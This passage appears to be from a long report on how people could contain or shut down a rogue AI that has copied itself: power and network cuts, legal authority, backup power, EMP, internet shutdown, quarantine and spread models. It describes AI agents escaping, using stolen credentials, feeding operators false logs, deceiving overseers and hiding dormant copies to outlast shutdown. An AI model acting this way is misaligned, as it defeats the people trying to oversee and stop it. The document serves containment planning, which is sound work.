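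The AIs that people worry about most are the least able to hide on such devices. According to Nolan, some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 TB, which is all the memory of 625 television boxes. If passing a result from one box to the next took 20 milliseconds, generating each token would take more than 12 seconds. A rogue frontier model could leave a smaller model behind on household devices, but that model would be much weaker than the one responders had shut down.

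A slow model can still do some kinds of damage quickly, because an ordinary program it has written runs at the device's full speed. In 2016, criminals without any AI used the Mirai malware to take over large numbers of cameras and routers and knock major websites offline by flooding them with traffic. An AI that controlled a million television boxes could do something similar, even if it needed a week to write the program. This would be disruptive and expensive, but far less severe than the catastrophes people have in mind when they propose cutting off data centers.

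The larger worry is that an AI could keep running on television boxes until people turn the data centers back on, and then find a way onto a faster machine. It wouldn't need to accomplish anything else while the data centers are off.

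## Cutting power and network links to known facilities

Premise 3 of the containment argument is that people can cut facilities off in time. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither the US federal government nor the states could switch off the electricity quickly within the law. Their white paper for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University covers only US facilities where developers or other companies run finished models.

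### A ladder of six responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in escalating steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the agent | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
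| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | Many private companies must act, one missed link is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
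| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The agent escapes of 2026 tested the first three rungs. At OpenAI, detection took eleven days and some agents used stolen keys that the company didn't know about, but shutting down the model worked. Nobody has reported using the last three rungs against an AI.

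Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why responders might need rung 6. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could make all of this happen at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false records.

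That is a good reply, but an AI that can do all this may well be able to copy itself to another site, and then a power cut would come too late. Rung 6 is therefore useful mainly against an AI that can defeat its developer but can't copy itself elsewhere.

### When a power cut would be most wanted

Colgan and colleagues think the authorities would most want to cut power when a moderately dangerous AI is running on identifiable hardware and its developer can't stop it. They don't base their case on an AI that is about to destroy civilisation, because officials might then quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

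In their example, a developer licenses the weights of a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies keep their computers. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails.

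Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody has a complete list of them, so rung 2 fails too. The agent then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. The firm notices nothing because the agent has been giving it false logs.

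Much of this resembles what happened in July, when Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents were attacking it. The licence is more unusual, because developers usually don't release the weights of their best models.

Even in this example, either the firm or the data center's operator could still switch off the rented machines. A court order would be necessary only if both refused. The firm might refuse because its records look normal and the agent is bringing in money. The operator might worry about breaking its contract with a paying customer. But a few hundred victims, including hospitals, would put a lot of pressure on both companies, and one of them would probably give in before a judge had to decide.

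### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the authorities may not know where the AI is. The sites that could run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. A chip register would help locate only the clusters large enough to be listed on it.

Victims also tend to see a different machine from the one running the model. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents used a rented machine at Modal as a relay, while the model ran at OpenAI. If the authorities had traced the attack to the relay and cut power to the whole building, they would have disrupted Modal's other customers and left the model running.

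### Backup power

When a data center loses grid power, batteries take over immediately, and diesel generators usually start within about a minute. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

Two incidents in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, illustrate the problem. In July 2024, a transmission line failure led to the sudden loss of 1.5 gigawatts of demand. A year later, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter post *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites the state's environment department.

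In the largest incident, on July 22, 2026, many data centers switched to backup power at the same time after a fault on a transmission line (TechNews, 2026, a Taiwanese news site). *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the drop in demand at 3.8 gigawatts, a record for PJM, which operates the largest American grid. If the authorities had ordered the utility to disconnect those data centers, the backup equipment would have responded in much the same way.

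Some data centers barely need the grid. Bloomberg Government's *Push to Make US Voters Love AI* (2026) says that President Trump and several state governors want AI companies to buy or generate their own electricity, so that voters don't blame data centers for higher bills. Bode reports in Techdirt on a lawsuit over 57 gas turbines that power xAI's data centers around Memphis, home of Colossus 2. Responders might have to cut off the gas as well as the grid connection to shut down a site like that.

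Where the backup generators run on diesel, the authorities could stop fuel deliveries and wait, but data centers often store enough fuel for a day or two, which is a long time in an emergency. It is faster to send someone inside to shut off the generators, preferably someone who works there. Rung 6 therefore tends to lead back to rung 4, because the person who knows how to turn off the backup power works for the operator who refused to shut down the site.

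### Who may order a shutdown

American electricity law has no procedure for suddenly disconnecting a building because of what its computers are doing to people far away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The closest thing is Section 202(c) of the 1935 Federal Power Act, which gives the Energy Secretary certain powers over the temporary operation of the electricity system during emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Power Act*, 2026).

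But Section 202(c) is mostly about supplying electricity. It authorizes temporary connections between power plants and lines in a war or emergency, and Spotlight PA (2026) reports that officials have generally used it to let generators run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. Luke and Harrison (2026) report that during a winter storm in early 2026, the Energy Secretary also let two grid operators and the utility Duke Energy tell data centers to turn on backup generators. These kept the computers running while freeing electricity for other customers.

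PJM later proposed a procedure that would force data centers onto backup generators when electricity supplies ran dangerously low (Slashdot, *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*). Even this limited authority is controversial. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more responsibility during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

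Texas has gone further. The Spokesman-Review describes a state law that lets the grid operator shut off data centers to prevent blackouts like those of 2021, when more than 200 people died after a winter storm. Lawmakers can therefore agree on a shutoff in advance, even in a state that welcomes the industry. But the law is meant for electricity shortages, and a rogue AI can do a great deal of damage when there is no shortage. A grid operator who only wanted to save electricity would also be satisfied if a data center switched to diesel, which could keep the AI running.

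Colgan and colleagues therefore think the courts are the realistic way to compel a shutdown. American judges can grant temporary orders within hours if an applicant shows that urgent harm is likely. But the applicant must first identify the right defendant, find a legal basis for the order, and persuade the judge that an AI is out of control when the firm's logs show nothing wrong. Heatmap News warns that this could take long enough for the AI to copy itself.

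The law might matter less in practice than on paper, because a utility could agree to disconnect a site after a phone call from the White House and deal with the lawsuits later. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used emergency powers meant for wars and sudden crises to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration that reads the law so broadly might also be willing to order a disconnection and defend it afterwards. Still, a utility's lawyers would want to know who was responsible if a hospital lost its records, and arguing about that could easily take hours.

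Legislation could settle much of this, but Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. According to DW, one American "kill switch" bill would have an AI company disable or throttle a rogue agent's technical processes instead of using a physical switch. That would help on the first three rungs, while the company still had control.

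### When an order comes too late

Colgan and colleagues add an important caveat. If an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order, pulling the plug is unlikely to work. Including the steps in between, a shutdown works only if:

time to detect + time to locate + time to get an order + time to carry it out < time the AI needs to copy itself elsewhere

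In Palisade's experiment, a small model took about 54 minutes to copy itself to each new machine, so even a same-day court order would have been too slow. Anthropic estimated that another small model would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a copy on a household device. A court order issued within a day might come before the copy was ready, if the authorities already knew about the AI and where it was.

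The people able to cut power or network links probably wouldn't know in time that they needed to. OpenAI's alarm came eight days after its agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, much longer than either model needed. In the Brown scenario, the agent operates for several weeks before anybody notices, so a power cut can succeed only because the agent hasn't copied itself by then.

A power cut would be most useful against an agent that is too large to move easily and too well hidden for its developer to stop. The agent in the Brown scenario could fit this description. It uses a frontier model, which might need many linked servers for every copy. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, but the experiments don't support such a strong claim. Palisade's copies needed GPUs with a lot of memory, and Anthropic's worm depended on a separate server.

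### Cutting the network or cutting the power

Disconnecting a site from the internet is usually a better first step than cutting its power. The table compares the two methods for a site that holds the model's weights. The times are rough estimates.

| | Network links | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Keeps running, but can't act outside the site | Stops |
| Evidence in the computers' memory | Survives | Disappears, though files on disk remain |
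| Programs the agent left on other machines | Keep running without new instructions | Keep running without new instructions |
| Time needed if the operator helps | Minutes | Minutes for one customer, longer for a whole building |
| Time needed if the operator refuses | Until every carrier has acted, perhaps hours or days | Until somebody stops the generators or the fuel runs out, perhaps days |
| Time needed to undo it | Minutes | Hours or more |

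A network cut preserves evidence of what the agent did and which credentials it created. It is also easy to reverse if the alarm is false, which might make officials more willing to order it early.

A network cut has to be complete. A large data center may have links to many carriers, and the AI can keep using any link that responders miss. It could also still reach other computers inside the building. If responders can't be sure they have found every link, they will need to cut the power too, including backup power.

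The damage to other people depends mostly on where responders cut the power or network links. A colocation operator can unplug one customer's cables or switch off the circuits to one customer's racks. A utility can only disconnect the whole building, which might also hold a bank's payment system or a hospital's patient records. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that grid problems or attacks on AI data centers can set off cascading failures in other critical infrastructure. It also notes that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so customers who lost one data center would have trouble finding space in another.

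### From one site to thousands

Cutting power and network links is much harder if the AI is running at many sites, or if nobody knows where it is running. Suppose the authorities have a 99% chance of completely isolating any given site, which is very optimistic. If the AI has one copy, they will almost certainly stop it. If it has copies at 100 sites, the chance of stopping all of them is only 37%. If it has a copy at each of 4,000 sites, about 40 will survive.

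This calculation treats the failures as independent, but many would have a common cause, such as a government that refused to cooperate. Colgan and colleagues consider only American authority, and even a perfect American system would not shut down the AI computing power in other countries, which is about a quarter of the world's total. Other governments would need their own legal powers, and would have to trust evidence that might come from a rival. Each would also have a reason to wait, because a country that shut down its data centers first would suffer if the others didn't follow. Gruetzemacher writes that stopping an AI that had become entrenched worldwide would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

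Disconnecting many sites at once could also damage the grid, which has to keep supply and demand matched at all times. In July, the sudden drop in demand in Virginia caused voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago, McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*. TechNews reports that conditions returned to normal after about ten minutes. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database could draw more than five times as much power as the grid lost that morning, although they are on several different grids. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) expects mandatory rules soon that would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. Those rules should make accidental disconnections less likely, but they wouldn't make it safe to deliberately disconnect everything at once. Grid operators could disconnect sites in stages,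 but that would give the AI more time.

The harm to everyone else would grow faster than the number of sites shut down. If one data center closes, its most important customers can perhaps move to another, but they can't if thousands close. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response based on the severity of the incident, and reserves shutting down the power system for the worst, where the alternative might be human extinction. Losing power on that scale could directly affect life-support equipment. The authorities would also have to eliminate the AI before reconnecting everything, or the threat would return.

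### What an agreement or a drill could fix

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and other researchers at RAND (2025), examined these gaps a year before the attack on Hugging Face. It found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also lacked a common way to analyse the danger or recognise its early signs. Detection depended heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little validation by outsiders.

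Two events at OpenAI in 2026 support this diagnosis. The company dismissed an alarm in June, and in July it failed to realise that it and Hugging Face were dealing with the same attack. Somani and colleagues had recommended clear escalation procedures for developers, regular training exercises, and closer coordination between companies and governments. They also wanted governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to track computing resources.

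Preparation would remove many of the delays in the Brown scenario. Lawmakers could decide who may order a shutdown, what evidence that person needs, and who pays if the alarm is false. Data center operators could keep current lists of their network links and agree in advance to turn off backup generators when they receive a valid order. Customers that run essential services could arrange space elsewhere. Canada has a partial precedent in Hydro-Québec, which can require cryptocurrency miners to reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice.

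A drill would show whether these arrangements work. It might reveal that the emergency number goes to an empty office at night, or that a forgotten generator starts automatically. Such problems are easy to fix at one site but would be very difficult to fix at thousands during an emergency. Repeated drills could also give a more realistic figure than 99% for the chance of isolating a site.

Gruetzemacher thinks some preparations could be made now without much political difficulty. One example is circuit breakers, automatic measures that stop a process quickly and are easy to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Gruetzemacher recommends them mainly for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. For an AI that deliberately resists, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, which would require the kind of authorisation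 governments use for national security.

An international agreement could settle in advance who would act on whose evidence, as a drill does for companies. But it wouldn't bind governments that didn't join, and a drill can't include a cluster that nobody knows about. Preparation also wouldn't help much against an AI that had copied itself before anybody noticed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains control of significant resources before people detect the danger.

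Preparation might also make officials more willing to act. An official who expects a shutdown to kill hospital patients will want to be very sure it is necessary before ordering it, and may wait until it is too late. Gruetzemacher argues that stronger food and drug supply chains and more robust power systems would make officials more likely to order a necessary shutdown, because they would know people could survive it.

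## Stopping an AI that has already spread worldwide

If an AI has copied itself to machines in many countries before anyone isolates its data center, responders don't know where all the copies are and have no authority over many of the places they might be. The kill switches companies are now building don't help much here. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs, but it covers only agents that run under a customer's own account.

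*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one. Vermeer concludes that none of them is likely to work reliably. He is much more hopeful about local measures. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, he thinks a cut-off switch for a single site is probably "technically trivial" and that local action could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

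### Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons

One idea is to set off a nuclear explosion in space to destroy the computers that the AI runs on, or at least their electricity supply. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that reaches the ground over a wide area. The fastest part of the pulse creates high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer cables pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

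Nobody knows how much equipment a pulse would destroy, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting one off. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, so the same conductor would pick up only 50 volts. Some protection against static electricity, which many modern devices have, would also help them survive. Vermeer suspects that the construction of large computing facilities would shield them especially well. The pulse might therefore do more damage to the grid, and perhaps to electronics in ordinary houses, than to data centers.

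The pulse from one explosion can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

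Disabling only the known data centers would take far fewer weapons. But as Vermeer points out, authorities who knew where the data centers were could cut their power instead. A pulse has an advantage only against machines that nobody has located, and those machines are the reason so many explosions would be needed.

The attack would do enormous harm to people by cutting off electricity, communications and computers, all of which they might need to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might hurt humanity more than it hurt the AI. American nuclear weapons would also be going off above other countries, which might respond with their own unless they had received very convincing warnings. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for a worthwhile attack could be met.

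### Shutting down the internet

A worldwide internet shutdown would leave the copies running but keep them from spreading and working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The first method uses the system by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network operators all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies simultaneously, and most are probably based abroad. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials had no quick, lawful way to cut power to even one data center, so they seem unlikely to be able to take over the world's main networks within hours. Automatic monitoring systems might also reverse the change.

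Another approach is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer finds this more tractable because only 12 organisations run the root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the system's records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Names exist mainly for people's convenience, so losing them would harm people much more than a capable AI.

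The most thorough method is to physically disconnect the exchanges, which are buildings where networks meet, and the undersea cables that carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic. More than 1,000 exchanges exist, and over 600 cables are active or planned. Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible in any useful time because of private links and satellites, but he estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

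How much this would slow an AI depends on what it needs to send. The table shows the minimum time to transfer two of the models from earlier examples as connections get worse.

| Link speed | 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | Frontier-scale model (10 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 14 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 18 minutes | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 30 hours | 2.5 years |

A partial shutdown could therefore almost stop a very large model from copying itself, and would seriously slow a small one. It would do much less to prevent copies from coordinating, because even the slowest of these links can carry a message of a few thousand characters in under a tenth of a second. Only a region with no working links would be cut off from the others.

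Meanwhile, people would lose services that depend on the internet, including parts of finance, public safety, traffic control and industry. They would also have to organise the search for the remaining copies of the AI without the internet. Vermeer stresses that none of these methods would remove the AI from any machine.

### AI against AI

Vermeer discusses two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. He credits this idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it. Vermeer thinks both are among the measures in his paper that are more likely to work, but neither exists.

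Both the vermin and the hunter would have to break into computers and keep running there, against an opponent that could do the same. Vermeer suggests building an off switch into the vermin, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Restricting the hunter enough to be sure of controlling it may leave it too limited to win, but looser restrictions may result in a second rogue AI. The hunter could use whole data centers openly, while the rogue AI would have to rely on computers it had hacked.

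A modest precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks. Blaster was also an easy target because it couldn't react.

These tools conflict with the other measures. A hunter can't spread once the internet is switched off, and it loses its main advantage if the authorities shut down the data centers. Vermeer proposes using specialised AI first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses only as a last resort. The authorities would then have to leave the rogue AI connected while they waited to see whether the hunter was working.

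### Containing an AI and eliminating it

An internet shutdown or a power cut can only contain an AI, because copies left on disk could start again once the power and connections returned. Eliminating the AI, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, is a separate step.

An AI could also prepare for this. In Gruetzemacher's example, it stores its weights in pieces on many household devices and leaves behind a simple program that restarts it once people relax the restrictions.

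A quarantine therefore has to last until people have cleaned or replaced the infected machines. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" and checking them before they return to normal use. If the authorities had cut the power, they could disconnect the networks before turning it back on, so that the AI could not spread during the checks. Replacing the equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the AI had nearly destroyed civilisation.

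Cleaning infected computers is especially hard if the rogue AI is an open-weight model. Many people have the model's file for ordinary reasons, so finding it on a computer doesn't show that the rogue AI is running there, and anyone can download the file again after it is deleted. Responders would have to look for the program and instructions that turned the model into a rogue agent, which are much smaller than the model and easier to change.

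The alternative is to repeat the quarantine whenever the AI grows back. Suppose the AI has infected 10,000 machines and each round of cleaning removes 99% of the copies, leaving 100. If the number of copies doubles every three days, as it might on household devices, the AI takes about 20 days to reach 10,000 machines again, and people could live fairly normally between quarantines. If the number doubles every 2.4 hours, as in the extrapolation from Palisade's experiment, the AI takes 16 hours, and repeated quarantines would be little better than a permanent one.

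Pressure to end a quarantine early would be strong. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could make supply chains collapse, and that a contained AI would probably keep quiet, which would make it tempting to reconnect everything. He recommends keeping each measure in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, but his framework doesn't cover how to verify this. Nobody has a good way to prove that the last copy is gone, which is also a problem when deleting a model's weights.

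The chip licensing that O'Gara and colleagues discuss might stop copies that nobody can find. Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who suggests requiring data-center chips to receive a signal from the authorities every minute to keep running. But this wouldn't affect older chips, gaming cards or television boxes, and a fault in the signal could shut down everyone's licensed chips at once.

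### What players did in two exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, about a third of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts. The players took the roles of senior National Security Council members advising the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players spent much of their time on that question because their response depended on the answer. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data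 centers that might be compromised.

A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. In all four runs the players wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but didn't know which ones or whether the government could do it. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organise a response. Players in two runs worried about public reaction and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

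Many players thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real AI, since the designers had decided in advance that the agents would be everywhere. The exercise is better evidence about how prepared people are, because experienced officials facing the crisis lacked a plan and didn't know what they could switch off. Smith and colleagues use the games to find out which information and plans are missing.

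*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a Washington exercise in which players unplugged the world's servers and still lost. This is weaker evidence because it was a single game, recounted in AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, and the players themselves judged that they had lost. But the game illustrates a drawback that applies whatever the rogue AI's abilities. Unplugging everything also shut down the AI systems that might have helped the players against it.

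### Winning without reaching every copy

Optimists can reply that responders don't have to find every copy. An AI population shrinks whenever it loses copies faster than it adds them, so a partial disconnection could be enough if it slowed the spread while people patched and cleaned their machines.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model of this, borrowed from ecology. In each round, the agents try to gain access to more computers:

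change in population per round = N × (κ × p − μ)

Here N is the number of active agents, p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost. The population shrinks if p is less than μ ÷ κ.

If the agents work alone, the chance that a copying attempt succeeds, p, doesn't depend on how many agents there are. In Palisade's experiment, the best small model succeeded in a third of its attempts, and an attempt took roughly an hour. If each success adds one copy, responders would have to remove more than a third of all copies in that time. If they can't, the number of copies can be expected to grow again even from a single survivor.

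If the agents instead need one another, so that p rises with their number, there can be a critical population below which they die out. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents working together succeed 10% of the time, and each doubling of their number cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The table shows the critical population if a success doubles the number of agents. The first row is from Crawley and Tanaka's paper, and the others follow from the same formula.

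| Agents lost per round | Critical population |
|---|---|
| 20% | 463 |
| 25% | about 2,900 |
| 30% | about 21,000 |

In this example, a modest improvement in finding and removing agents makes a large difference. Splitting them up would help too. With a 20% loss rate, a population of 2,000 agents would grow, but if a disconnection divided it into 20 groups of 100 that couldn't communicate, every group would shrink.

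Crawley and Tanaka don't intend these numbers as predictions, and the results depend heavily on how much the agents gain from working together. If each doubling helped three times as much, raising losses from 20% to 30% would increase the critical population only from 49 to about 175, and the groups of 100 would grow at the 20% loss rate. Nobody has measured this gain for agents that are trying to spread. Palisade's copies each worked alone, while the agents in the Toronto worm shared passwords and GPUs, so both the smaller and the larger gain seem possible.

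*AgentWorm* (2026) uses a model from epidemiology for an attack that spreads from one AI agent to another. It assumes 40,000 agents that each contact five others per round, with 5% of infections cleaned up per round. With the most easily infected AI model, which catches the infection in 84% of contacts, the share of infected agents levels off at about 97%, according to the formula.

By the same formula, cleaning alone would have to remove about 81% of infections per round to end the outbreak, and disconnection alone would have to reduce contacts 80-fold. But if people removed 30% of infections per round, a tenfold reduction in contacts would be enough. This supports the optimists' main point that two incomplete measures can succeed together even when each would fail alone.

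The model is pessimistic in letting agents catch the same infection again as soon as someone has cleaned them. Patching can prevent that, although a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built can look for another way in. Each patch would still leave the worm with fewer easy targets, but it would give defenders more time only if people installed it faster than the AI found new weaknesses.

An AI that stopped spreading and waited would be the hardest case for the optimists. Crawley and Tanaka count only active agents, so their population excludes dormant copies on disks, which might survive several rounds of cleaning. Dormant copies would do little harm, though, and when they restarted, their number might be below the critical population, on a network that people had spent months repairing.
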